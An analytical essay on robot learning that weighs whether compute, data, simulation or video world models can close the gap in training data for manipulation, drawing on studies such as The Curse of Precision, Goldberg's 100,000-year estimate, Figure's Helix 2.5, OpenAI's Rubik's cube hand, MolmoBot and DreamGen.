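Compute may matter more where data are plentiful. *Physical AI* describes a study of self-driving software that used 500,000 hours of driving data. With more compute, the software made smaller prediction errors and drove better when its own decisions affected what happened next. Cars record such data on ordinary trips, but there is no comparable fleet of robot hands collecting data.

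### The cost of precision

Most of these studies measure how well a policy handles variety. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, studied how much data it takes to make a robot precise. In simulation, they trained a robot arm to insert a square peg into a square hole, stack two slender blocks, or roll a ball to a target. They varied the precision each task required. For the peg task, they varied the gap between the peg and the hole from 10 millimetres down to 4.

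They trained more than 100 policies with the same imitation learning algorithm, Diffusion Policy, on datasets of different sizes, such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations. They judged the policies by success rate in the simulator rather than by prediction error, because they had found that lower prediction error did not reliably mean a higher success rate.

At each clearance, the failure rate followed a power law in the number of demonstrations, N:

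log(failure rate) = a × log N + b.

Since a is negative, more data means fewer failures. Cutting the failure rate to a tenth requires increasing N by a factor of 10^(1/|a|).

| Clearance | Fitted a | Data needed for a tenth of the failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | −0.72 | 25 times as much |
| 7 mm | −0.58 | 53 times |
| 6 mm | −0.49 | 110 times |
| 5 mm | −0.35 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | −0.19 | 180,000 times |

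Cutting failures tenfold would take a robot from failing once in ten attempts to failing once in a hundred. A company could achieve this with a larger dataset when the robot has 10 millimetres to spare, but not when it has 4, because even starting from 2,000 demonstrations the company would need 360 million. Four millimetres is a loose fit by household standards, since a key has only a fraction of a millimetre to spare in its lock.

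The larger factors are rough estimates, because each point on the curves comes from a single training run and a small error in the exponent a changes the factor greatly when a is close to zero. If the true value at 4 millimetres were −0.22 instead of −0.19, the factor would fall from 180,000 to about 35,000. The trend is much more certain than the exact factors, because the exponent moves closer to zero at every step from 10 millimetres to 4 and the other two tasks show the same pattern.

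Xu and colleagues then fitted a second law, for the data needed to reach a fixed success rate at precision P:

log N = m/(P − c) + n.

Here m and n are constants and c is a limit, which for the peg is 2.35 millimetres. As the clearance P approaches c, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the data requirement. Reducing the clearance from 10 millimetres to 4 raises 1/(P − c) by 0.48, and reducing it from 4 to 3 raises it by another 0.93. The second reduction would therefore multiply the data requirement by about the square of the factor for the first. If the first multiplied it by a thousand, the second would multiply it by nearly a million.

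More demonstrations of the same kind don't change c. Changes to the rest of the system do.

- Without the camera on the robot's wrist, c rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres.
- With clearer demonstrations, it fell to 1.27.
- With less variety in the task, it fell to 1.00.

Surprisingly, the policy learned better from the clearer demonstrations even though they came from a less reliable program. The original demonstrations came from a cautious program that made two small corrections at the entrance to the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. The replacement went straight in and succeeded only about half the time, but Xu and colleagues kept only its successes. The cautious program's demonstrations were probably harder to learn from because it sometimes moved differently in situations that looked the same to the policy, so the policy couldn't tell whether to correct again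 or push.

The third result suggests that making robots more general may make precision harder to achieve. In the easier version, only the positions of the objects changed, while in the original their angles and sizes changed too. This added variety more than doubled c, and a robot that has to fit any plug into any socket faces much more variety than this.

Compute did make a decisive difference in one task, rolling the ball. More data brought no predictable improvement when the policy used a small network, but with a much larger network the results followed the power law almost perfectly. As with GEN-0, the model had to be big enough before more data could help.

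The experiment does not establish c as a law of nature. Xu and colleagues never tested a clearance below 4 millimetres, so the limit of 2.35 lies outside their measurements. The formula also assumes that a limit exists, and a formula without one might fit five points equally well. Some of the data requirements behind the second law are extrapolations from the first. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a real robot, and reinforcement learning, which lets a policy practise the difficult moment, might produce different curves. Factory robots have long inserted parts precisely without demonstrations, using exact models of the arm and the forces on it. The limit was estimated for a policy that learns by imitation from cameras and joint positions, as many of today's general-purpose policies do.

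### What the curves can forecast

A scaling law helps engineers predict the effect of more data or a larger model when the method, the kind of data and the test stay the same. Xiaomi could use its curve to estimate how another 20,000 hours of recordings would affect sofa tidying, and Meta's team could predict the error of a model four times larger than any used to fit its curve. *Physical AI* concludes that the evidence supports consistent gains from varied data and from pretraining, but doesn't yet establish exponents that hold across studies, the best model size for a given budget, or a reliable link between loss and success.

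Forecasting generality is a different problem, because a scaling law predicts error only on a particular list of tasks. A curve for folding shorts doesn't predict error on wiring a building. The nearest available measurement of generality is a simulated kitchen benchmark that separates familiar tasks from new combinations of familiar skills. The full Xiaomi policy completed 80% of single-skill tasks and 57% of the longer tasks it had trained on, but only 32% of longer tasks in combinations it had never seen. The best earlier score on the same unseen combinations was about 15%, so progress on new combinations is possible. But no one has shown that this success rate follows a power law in any variable, and until someone does, we can't predict when robots will become general by extending the known curves.

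## The shortage of robot training data

The main argument against computing power being enough on its own is that training also requires data. A neural network learns from examples, and once it has learned what they contain, more computation on them adds little. The makers of language models could keep adding compute because people had already written an enormous amount of text for other purposes. Nobody had recorded robot experience on that scale, since hardly any robots were doing varied work. If the argument is right, a company that trained today's policies with a thousand times the compute would soon have little more to gain from its recordings.

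Robot policies had no archive to learn from comparable to the text available to language models. Text was plentiful even for the models that used the most of it. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned from about 300 billion tokens, according to Potter, while Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of good, accessible text at around 300 trillion. Developers could therefore enlarge their training sets about a thousandfold before running out. Text is also easy to turn into training examples, because a program can cut a passage at any point and have the model predict what comes next. One page yields hundreds of examples with known answers.

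Robot training data needs variety as well as volume. A robot that folds the same towel on the same table all day produces plenty of data, but almost none of it is new. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder calls the web a "Novelty Pump" because almost every new page contained something the model had not seen, even if it was only a new kind of typo, so the model couldn't rely on memorization. Training on web text worked even though most of it was poor. Cleaning one large crawl cut it from 6.1 terabytes to 750 gigabytes.

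### A hundredth of the compute

If robot developers are short of data rather than compute, they would be expected to use much less compute than the rest of the AI industry, and in 2025 they did. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models that had controlled real robots in manipulation tasks. It fitted one trend line to the largest of these and another to the largest AI models of any kind. On 6 August 2025, the trend line for robot models was at about 1% of the compute of the line for all AI models.

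| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Physical Intelligence | April 2025 | 6.1 × 10²² | 0.01% |
| Helix | Figure | February 2025 | 8.8 × 10²² | 0.02% |
| GR00T N1.5 | NVIDIA | June 2025 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| PaLM-SayCan | Google | August 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.5 (language) | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 42% |
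| Grok 4 (language) | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

The 1% figure overstates the compute used by the robot models of 2025. By that August the robot trend line had reached 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than any of that year's robot models had used. If a policy started from a model trained on text and images, Epoch AI also counted all the earlier training. GR00T N1.5 used the most compute it found for robot training specifically, about 10²³ FLOP, or a five-thousandth of Grok 4's total. But Epoch AI left out the compute developers used to generate artificial training data, as well as models it couldn't estimate well, including Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics.

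Epoch AI inferred that compute wasn't the obstacle, since many of the best robot models came from companies that were training far larger language models. It attributed the problem to a shortage of data, based on correspondence with roboticists and public commentary, and thought hardware might also play a part. This explanation is plausible, but the difference in size between the models doesn't establish it. A company may spend less on robots because chatbots earn more, or keep a robot's control model small so that it can run on the robot itself. Xiaomi's team had more recordings than it had the compute to use in its scaling experiments.

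Training runs for robots still looked small a year later. The largest world model in the Meta study of October 2026 took only about a five-thousandth as much compute as Grok 4. One reason, according to *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) from the American think tank FAI, is that robot developers use language models mainly for jobs such as interpreting commands, which small, older models already do well enough. The developers therefore put their effort into scaling their own models on their own data.

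General language models that control robots by writing code have complicated the comparison. Epoch AI counts all the training behind any part of a model that affects the robot's movements. By that rule, GPT-6.2 Astra is a robot model trained with as much compute as a frontier model, and the hundredfold gap has closed. Such models lead Playground's rankings, so training compute helps robots even when most of it is used on other kinds of data. But that much compute was evidently not enough to teach them to load a dishwasher.

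### Goldberg's 100,000 years

The best-known measure of the shortage comes from *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest teleoperated robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of data and had taken just under a year to collect. At that rate, Goldberg wrote, robots would have as much data as ChatGPT in 100,000 years.

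A rough calculation gives the same figure. Someone who read 240 words a minute without stopping would read 12.6 trillion words in 100,000 years. A token is about three-quarters of a word, so that is about 17 trillion tokens. Potter reports that the biggest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens.

The same conversion gives only about 1,800 years for GPT-3, which could already write fluently on most subjects. Nobody knows whether the robot equivalent of GPT-3 would need 1,800 years of data, 100,000 years or far more. Goldberg expects robots to need more data than language models because physical skill is more complex. Hours are also an imperfect unit for comparison, since an hour of repetitive robot video contains less new information than an hour of reading.

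The 100,000 years are also total recording time, which many people can share. If 100,000 operators each worked 2,000 hours a year, they could record all 877 million hours in under four and a half years. The difficulty is that the labour grows in proportion to the data. Goldberg explained in an interview, The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data.

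Collections have grown quickly since the editorial. Generalist AI's collection is 270,000 hours, or 31 years, and the one behind the study of self-driving software is 500,000 hours, or 57 years. In September, 新智元's *全球最大，谷歌Figure排队买！这个团队，撑起硅谷最火机器人* (2026) reported a scaling law for a model called Dyna-2 at a million hours, or 114 years.

Figure collects data on a much larger scale. Its *Introducing Index* describes an app that pays people to film themselves doing housework and other jobs. The app was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, which is 43,200 hours, or 4.9 years, every day. At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of video in about 56 years. Figure plans to increase the rate a hundredfold, which would cut the time to about 200 days. The company later reported 35 minutes a second, which shortens the 56 years to 48.

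Closing Goldberg's gap takes more than hours of data. He estimates that YouTube already holds about 35,000 years of video, a third of the total, but robots have not learned to cook from it.

### Why an hour of video is not an hour of robot action

Imitation learning needs recorded movements to copy, and video of a person doesn't record movement in a form that a robot can use. Software first has to estimate each finger's position in three dimensions from a flat image, often while the object being held hides part of the hand. Goldberg considers doing this accurately a major unsolved problem, with no solution in sight. Even a perfect record of the hand's movement couldn't be used directly as motor commands, because a robot's arm has different joints and proportions, and many robots have a two-jawed gripper instead of fingers. The video also doesn't show how hard the person squeezed.

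Other sources of data solve part of this problem at a higher price or with less variety.

| Source | What it costs | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | A robot and an operator for every hour | Images with the robot's exact movements | Often touch; places where nobody has taken a robot |
| Handheld grippers | A person and a tool, but no robot | Images with the gripper's path, in many places | The limits of the robot's arm and body |
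| Video of people | A person and a camera | A huge variety of tasks, places and objects | Motor commands, forces, exact finger positions |
| Robots at work | Little extra, if customers pay for the work | Real movements, including failures | Tasks that the robot can't yet do |

*Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, an essay by a roboticist who used to favour hand-designed methods, credits much of the recent growth in robot data to cheaper equipment. One research arm used to cost about $30,000, and a complete mobile teleoperation kit with four arms now costs little more. Handheld grippers reduce the cost further because a person can use one to record data in a kitchen without bringing a robot. As Potter understands it, though, only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful for training.

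Developers combine the sources for this reason. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* learned first from 100,000 hours of cheap handheld recordings, made in more than 1,700 settings. Xiaomi also collected over 7,200 hours of more expensive data with robots in real homes, about one hour for every 14 hours of handheld recordings. It used this data to fit what the policy had learned to actual robot bodies.

### Robots that learn from people

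Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) tested how much human video could add to a policy that already had robot experience. The researchers recorded people with wearable cameras, tracked the 3D positions of their hands, and treated them as one more type of robot. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a mixture of this video and related robot data, then tested it on four tasks in situations that only the video had covered. In one task, the robot data included putting eggs into cartons, but only the video showed how to sort them by colour. Adding the video roughly doubled performance across the four tasks.

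The benefit depended on earlier robot data. The researchers repeated the experiment with versions of π0.5 that had between none and all of its robot pretraining, and human video helped more in versions with more pretraining. In the egg task, policies without the video stopped improving at about 60% of the robot data, while policies with it continued to improve. With little pretraining, the network represented people and robots so differently that what it learned from one didn't carry over to the other. The egg video also showed a new rule for movements the robot could already make, which is easier to learn than a new movement.

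NVIDIA found a similar benefit with unfamiliar objects. Its GR00T N1.5 model succeeded with them 15% of the time without further training, and 55% of the time after training that included videos of people handling those objects. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from human video alone, but navigation requires less precision than handling objects.

For Helix 2.5, which it tested in 30 rented homes in September 2026, Figure reversed Physical Intelligence's order. It pretrained the model from random settings, using only Index, and then fine-tuned it separately for three chores with data collected in other places. For comparison, it trained a second policy for each chore on the same data without the pretraining. A Korean summary by 박 (2026), *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, gives the counts.

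| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fold four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Put away 13 to 15 toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Make a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text puts the lower total at 9%, although its own counts give 8.3%.

The conditions were strict. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and its fine-tuning data did not include the toys, towels or bedding. Staff scattered the objects without fixed positions. An attempt succeeded only if the robot finished the whole chore without a safety intervention. The evaluation was blind, and no tested chore made up more than 1.9% of the pretraining data, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Although Figure ran the test itself, this is the best evidence so far that recordings of people can help robots in unfamiliar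 homes.

"Zero-shot" here means only that the homes and objects were new. Each chore had its own fine-tuned policy, so no single policy did all three. The improvement would also look smaller if it were scored item by item. If a robot has to put away 14 toys to succeed, and the chance of failure is independent for each toy, a 40% success rate means about 94% per toy, and a 5% rate means about 81%. Pretraining would then have cut failures per toy by about two-thirds, which is a large gain but less dramatic than an eightfold rise in the success rate.

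The experiment also can't separate the effect of data from that of compute, because the pretrained policy had both seen far more recordings and received far more training. Figure didn't compare Index with another kind of pretraining either. The comparison policies in this test had no pretraining, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network already trained on images and text. Still, one result suggests that the new data is valuable. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of Helix 02 with half as much data for the specific chore, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where Figure tested it.

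### The debate in Atlanta

Roboticists disagree about whether collecting ever more data is the right plan. In May 2025, Goldberg moderated a formal debate on whether data will solve robotics at the close of ICRA, the field's largest research conference, in Atlanta. *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025) presents the arguments and appeared in the same journal as Goldberg's editorial.

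MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes both sides of a debate in which Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake argued for data. Rus said that physics provides good models of controlled settings, but that nobody can write down a model of laundry from first principles. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that cored and sliced apples of varying size and firmness. As the team added demonstrations from more tasks, the robot began to recover from its mistakes, which engineers previously had to program it to do. This is their best point, because it suggests that varied data can produce useful behaviour that nobody specified.

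Aude Billard, Leslie Kaelbling and Frank Park argued for models based on mathematics and physics. Billard objected that the success of language models is a poor precedent because real robot data is scarce, simulators are limited and physical tasks vary endlessly. Park pointed out that known principles of motion and force can help engineers decide what data to collect. Kaelbling was concerned about safety and warned, "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't."

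Billard's point about scarcity has weakened since, at least for video. Index now receives several times as much video in a day as the largest teleoperated dataset contained in 2025. Kaelbling's objection doesn't depend on how much data is available. A homeowner can't tell from Helix 2.5's success rate, for example, which attempts will fail.

Animesh Garg argued for combining the two approaches, and Tedrake concluded that robots will probably need both. Goldberg has the most concrete plan. He accepts Sutton's view that general learning methods will eventually win, but he doubts that investors will wait. He wants companies to use what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering" to make robots reliable enough to sell now. For example, a learned network might choose where to grasp a parcel, while conventional geometry works out the joint angles that bring the gripper there. Engineers can test and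 replace each part separately. The robots then record data as they work, and companies use it to improve them and move them on to related tasks.

This plan addresses the problem that general-purpose robots would be the ideal source of the varied data needed to build them. Waymo's robotaxis already collect data while they carry passengers. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. The machines still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person steps in. Ambi has used the data to help its robots stack parcels as well as sort them. That is progress, but stacking parcels is similar to sorting them, and neither teaches a robot much about handling wet dishes. Goldberg himself doesn't expect humanoid surgeons or butlers within ten years.

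### What money can buy

If companies can buy the missing data, the shortage doesn't refute the scaling claim, which is that performance rises predictably as developers increase data, model size and compute together. Xiaomi's and Figure's results support that claim for the tasks they tested. But they count against the narrower claim that compute alone is enough, because both companies had to pay people to record the data.

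Collecting 100,000 years of video looks affordable for a large company. Figure paid its contributors $15 million in about four months. That is about $3 per hour of video, assuming uploads ran at the full rate from the first day. They probably started slower, which would make the true average higher. At $3 an hour, 100,000 years of video would cost $2.6 billion. The same amount of teleoperation would cost about $26 billion, at an assumed $30 an hour for the robot and operator. Some of the money spent on video would go to unusable recordings, since Figure has to filter out poor-quality, fraudulent and near-duplicate uploads.

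But data doesn't get cheaper the way chips do, because an hour of filming still takes someone an hour. Index had 44,000 weekly contributors when it was receiving 43,200 hours of data a day, or about an hour a day per person. A hundredfold increase at that pace would need 4.4 million people and, at $3 an hour, $4.7 billion a year. Figure announced a budget of a little over $1 billion for data and compute together for the next 12 months. Exponential growth in data would therefore need exponential growth in spending or in the number of people willing to film their chores, unless robots start collecting data themselves. The essay on cheaper equipment predicts that they will, because human demonstrations will eventually run out.

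More data would also make compute more valuable. Epoch AI expects that if the data shortage eased, developers could draw on a large reserve of unused compute to improve robots faster. Figure is already preparing for this by committing $3.5 billion to computing. It will have access to as many as 100,000 NVIDIA chips, with the first due in the second half of 2027, according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026). If each chip were only as fast as an H100 and ran at 40% of its peak speed, 100,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. That is more than half the compute used to train Grok 4 and thousands of times the amount used to train the first Helix.

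## Replacing real experience with simulation

Filming takes people's time, but a computer can run a simulated robot's world faster than real time and in thousands of copies at once. Supporters of simulation argue that compute can fill the data gap because simulated experience requires only compute and policies trained on it work on real robots. They are right if both claims hold for the tasks a general-purpose robot has to do. The claims nearly hold for walking, but not yet for most work with the hands.

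### How a simulator produces experience

A physics simulator stores the position and velocity of every joint and object. At each step, it takes the policy's command and calculates the force from each motor. It then finds which surfaces are touching and calculates the forces between them, under two conditions. Solid objects can't pass through each other, and friction can't exceed the force pressing the surfaces together times a friction coefficient. The total force on each part gives its acceleration a, and the simulator updates its velocity v and position x over a short time Δt:

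v_new = v + a × Δt

x_new = x + v_new × Δt

The simulator then calculates what the robot's sensors would record, the policy responds with a new command, and the cycle repeats.

Graphics chips (GPUs) suit this work because they can do the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot this way on a single GPU. One of their illustrations has 4,000 copies of the robot. If each copy moved for half a second between updates of the policy, which was about the minimum that worked, 1,500 updates would give

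4,000 × 0.5 seconds × 1,500 = 3 million seconds,

or about 35 days of experience. Training on uneven ground took 20 minutes, so the simulation and learning together ran about 2,500 times faster than real time. At that speed, one GPU produces nearly seven years of experience a day.

### Training in many slightly wrong worlds

No simulator has exactly the right friction, masses and delays, so a policy usually does worse on the real robot than it did in training. This loss of performance is the simulation gap. Engineers narrow it by giving each copy of the world different properties, a method called domain randomization. Training then looks for the policy settings θ that maximize the average score over all these worlds:

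E[J(π_θ; ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

Here ξ is one set of physical properties, p is the range the engineers chose, and J is the policy's score in a simulated world with properties ξ. The real world then only has to resemble some part of that range.

Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground, added noise to the sensor readings and shoved the robot every ten seconds. For a policy that uses a camera, the images have to vary too. In *MuJoCo Playground*, Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues (2025) trained an arm to lift a small block while they changed the lighting, colours and camera position and delayed the gripper by up to a quarter of a second. The real arm lifted the block in all 12 attempts, although they had simplified the task by restricting the arm's movement to a flat plane.

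For *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), OpenAI trained a network on artificial images to locate a cube, with and without randomization. Randomization reduced the error on real images from 69 millimetres to 6.5, and the error in simulation from 3 millimetres to 2.6.

Variety can matter more than accuracy. In an experiment described in *Physical AI*, policies trained in one faithful copy of a real scene succeeded in the real scene 25% of the time, compared with 90% for policies trained in a set of looser imitations. But randomizing simulator settings over very wide ranges produces overcautious policies, and no choice of friction values will help if the simulator leaves out something important, such as how a soft gripper pad bends.

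### Walking and balance

Simulated training has been most successful for walking. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) trained walking policies for two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on one gaming graphics card. The simulated robots crossed rough ground while the program shoved them, delayed their commands and varied their mass and friction. The scoring rule mainly rewarded matching a commanded speed and staying upright. It had fewer than ten terms, while earlier rules often had more than 20. Both policies worked on the real robots. With four larger GPUs, the team also trained a policy that made a real G1 dance for more than two minutes.

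Practically every company that makes a humanoid now trains it to walk by trial and error in simulation, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The robotics company Skild trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and that policy kept a four-legged robot under control even after engineers sawed its legs in half.

For walking, computing power spent on simulation is nearly enough. The walking policies needed no recordings of people or robots walking, although engineers still had to write the scoring rule and build an accurate model of the robot. Rudin and colleagues also used a model of the motors learned from data, because the motors were too complex to describe by hand. Walking suits simulation because the robot touches the world mainly through its feet, its makers know the shape and weight of every part, and many different footsteps will keep it upright. Few of these advantages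 apply to a robot hand holding an unfamiliar object.

### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's robot hand was the most ambitious early attempt to extend training in simulation to manipulation. The hand had to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube without dropping it. An ordinary algorithm chose which faces to turn, so the policy had to learn only the hand's movements. It practised for about 13,000 simulated years over several months, on 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

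Training started in a single simulated world. Whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of the current range for some property, such as the cube's size or friction, the program widened that range. OpenAI then tested several versions of the policy ten times each on the real hand, using a scramble that takes 26 face rotations to solve, the most any cube can require.

| Training and sensing | First 15 rotations | All 26 rotations |
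|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Widening ranges, about two weeks | 0% | 0% |
| Widening ranges, long run | 30% | 10% |
| Widening ranges, longest run | 60% | 20% |
| Same policy as above, cameras only | 20% | 0% |

In all but the last row, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. The table suggests that much more simulated practice can turn failure into partial success, which is consistent with the argument for simulation. It doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because OpenAI also improved the simulator, the training method and the network during those months. Training also took an enormous amount of computing power for a skill with one object, and the hand still failed eight times in ten on the full scramble.

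Another OpenAI test showed how fragile transfer could be. An older policy for turning a plain block had averaged 18.8 successful turns in a row, but it averaged only 4.0 when OpenAI ran it again after changes to the physical set-up.

### Contact, cloth and liquids

Zakka and colleagues used the same simulator for many tasks, so their experiments allow a fair comparison of easy and hard physics. Their walking policies worked well on real robots, and an arm that pushed a foam yoga block into position succeeded in 86% of 35 attempts. But a robot hand that had to keep turning a cube to new positions typically managed only three or four turns before it failed. The cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm, and sometimes two fingers locked together because the cheap hand flexed.

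Contact is hard to simulate because forces change abruptly over tiny distances. MuJoCo, the physics engine that both OpenAI and Zakka and colleagues used, lets solid objects overlap slightly so that the equations are easier to solve. The overlap hardly matters for a foot on a floor, but when a robot pushes a plug into a tight socket, the simulated plug may slide in where a real one would jam. Reinforcement learning makes such errors more harmful because it reinforces any movement that scores well, including one that works only because of a flaw in the simulator. *Physical AI* recommends replaying successful attempts with smaller time steps and discarding those that fail.

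Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. A simulator can track a rigid plate with just a position and an orientation, but a shirt can bend at every point, and its movement depends on its stiffness and friction. Some methods can guarantee that simulated cloth never passes through itself, but somebody still has to measure a particular shirt's stiffness or guess a range. Liquids and loose materials such as rice are also hard to simulate accurately. More compute allows smaller time steps and finer detail, but it doesn't supply physical properties such as the friction of a wet plate.

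A robot learning by trial and error also needs an occasional success to learn from. A simulated robot that moves at random may never drive in a nail, even in millions of attempts. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers gave a simulated hand points for intermediate steps. The hand took 50 hours to learn to hammer, and its technique was still awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours and hammered better. People therefore contribute to simulated training by giving demonstrations or writing the scoring rule. Zakka and colleagues doubt that writing the rule will be easy to automate, because the rule has to express what people want the robot to do.

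### A test of large-scale variety

*MolmoB0T* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is the best test of whether a huge variety of simulated scenes can overcome these problems. Ranjay Krishna, one of the project's supervisors, told Understanding AI that the team was betting on diversity to close the simulation gap. Scripted planners with access to every object's exact position in the simulator produced 1.7 million successful demonstrations, totaling 5,704 hours, in 94,200 simulated environments. A policy called MolmoBot, built on a network already trained on ordinary images and text, learned by imitating these demonstrations rather than by trial and error. This training used no data from a real robot.

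Using a real arm in four rooms, MolmoBot put objects such as bananas and mugs into containers in 79.2% of 120 attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data, succeeded in 39.2%. This disproves the common belief that manipulation policies always need some real robot data. But π0.5 had learned a wider range of tasks, so the result doesn't show that simulated data is twice as good. The team also trained a copy of π0, an older Physical Intelligence model, on the same simulated data as MolmoBot, and it succeeded 46.5% of the time. Much of MolmoBot's lead must therefore have come from its network and how the team trained it.

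The results for opening doors were worse. A specialized version of the policy opened 78% of doors in simulation. On a real robot, it grasped the handle in four of nine attempts and opened the door in two, though hardware faults interrupted the test.

The team also varied the training data for a simple picking task. More demonstrations helped, but more environments made little difference, and more kinds of object soon stopped helping on the real robot. By contrast, Lin and colleagues had found that new environments mattered more than extra demonstrations when the data came from real recordings. The smallest simulated set may already have had enough variety for this task. In any case, the result gives little support to the idea that variety alone closed the gap.

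MolmoBot learned only tasks with rigid or hinged objects, because current simulators handle those well. The team left cloth, rope, food, liquids and tight insertions to future work. Krishna and Skild's chief executive, Deepak Pathak, expect that enough simulated variety will prepare robots for much more, but most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

### What simulated experience costs

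Simulating household manipulation is much slower than simulating walking. With 100 data-centre GPUs, the Allen Institute produced 88 hours of usable experience per hour, so each GPU worked slightly slower than real time. The computer had to render camera images and spent half its time setting up scenes and tasks, and the planners failed in 20% to 75% of attempts, depending on the task. An hour of data cost $2 to $5 at commercial rates. Figure pays roughly as much for an hour of human video, but the simulated data includes the robot's exact movements.

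At that speed, 100,000 GPUs could produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience in about 14 months. Compute can therefore supply this much data, but variety is harder to achieve, because the Allen Institute's data covers only six kinds of task, and each task needed a planner that could already perform it in the simulator.

Building the scenes also takes work. Every object needs a suitable weight, solid surfaces and friction, and even a photorealistic cabinet is useless for practice if its hinge is in the wrong place. AI is starting to do this work. *Physical AI* describes a system called SceneSmith that furnishes rooms with about 71 objects each, 95.6% of which stay in place when the simulation starts. In a test called Video2World, AI agents had to rebuild a scene and the action in it from a video. The best of nine agents produced a working version 25.5% of the time, compared with 58.8%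 when people helped. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recovered the shapes of objects more accurately than any other agent, but produced a working version only 10.7% of the time. If these agents improve, compute will replace more of the human labour, but someone will still have to check the simulated objects against real ones.

Most developers combine simulated and real data. NVIDIA's *R²D²*, a company research digest, reports that adding simulated data raised success by an average of 38% over training on real data alone, even with 400 real demonstrations. A study of robots pushing objects, summarized in *Physical AI*, found that simulation multiplied success by two to seven when real data was scarce, but the gains levelled off unless the amount of real data also grew. If this pattern holds more widely, simulation makes each real recording more useful, but developers will still need more of them.

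### Video generators as simulators

A world model learns from video to predict what a camera will see next, so nobody has to write physics equations for cloth or measure a shirt. A robot can use these predictions to choose its movements, as in Meta's experiments, or a single network can predict both the video and the movements. Developers can also generate videos in advance and train an ordinary policy on them.

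Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, tested the use of generated videos as training data at NVIDIA. Their method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a video generator on recordings of the robot, so that it learns how the robot's body moves.
2. Give it a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and let it generate a video of the robot doing the task.
3. Use a second network, an inverse dynamics model, to estimate which movement would lead from one frame to the next.
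4. Train a policy on the videos and the estimated movements.

The recordings contained 2,884 demonstrations of a humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. For each of 14 new behaviours, the team generated 50 videos and trained a policy on those alone. The average score on the real robot rose from 11.2% to 43.2%. In places the recordings had never shown, it rose from 0% to 28.5% over 13 tasks. These scores aren't pure success rates because some tasks gave partial credit, such as half a point for picking up the bottle without pouring. The policy scored 95% at watering flowers and 90% at hitting a keyboard, but only 10% at closing a lunchbox.

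This is progress on tasks physics engines handle badly, and people only had to supply photographs and instructions. But the videos take a lot of compute. In a separate experiment in simulated kitchens, generating 240,000 examples took 54 hours on 1,500 GPUs, or about 20 minutes of GPU time each. The Allen Institute's demonstrations took about 14 seconds each, on a different type of GPU. Returns also diminished, since each roughly equal gain in success required multiplying the number of generated examples.

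One objection is that a world model can reproduce only the physics in its training data. If its training videos rarely show a plug jamming, it will tend to predict that the plug goes in. *Physical AI* confirms that models trained on demonstrations tend to predict success, because demonstrations contain few failures. A policy that practises in such a model can learn mistakes because the model predicts that they will succeed. The scaling law that Zholus and colleagues fitted also supports the objection, because its floor limited how much compute could improve a world model trained on a fixed set of recordings.

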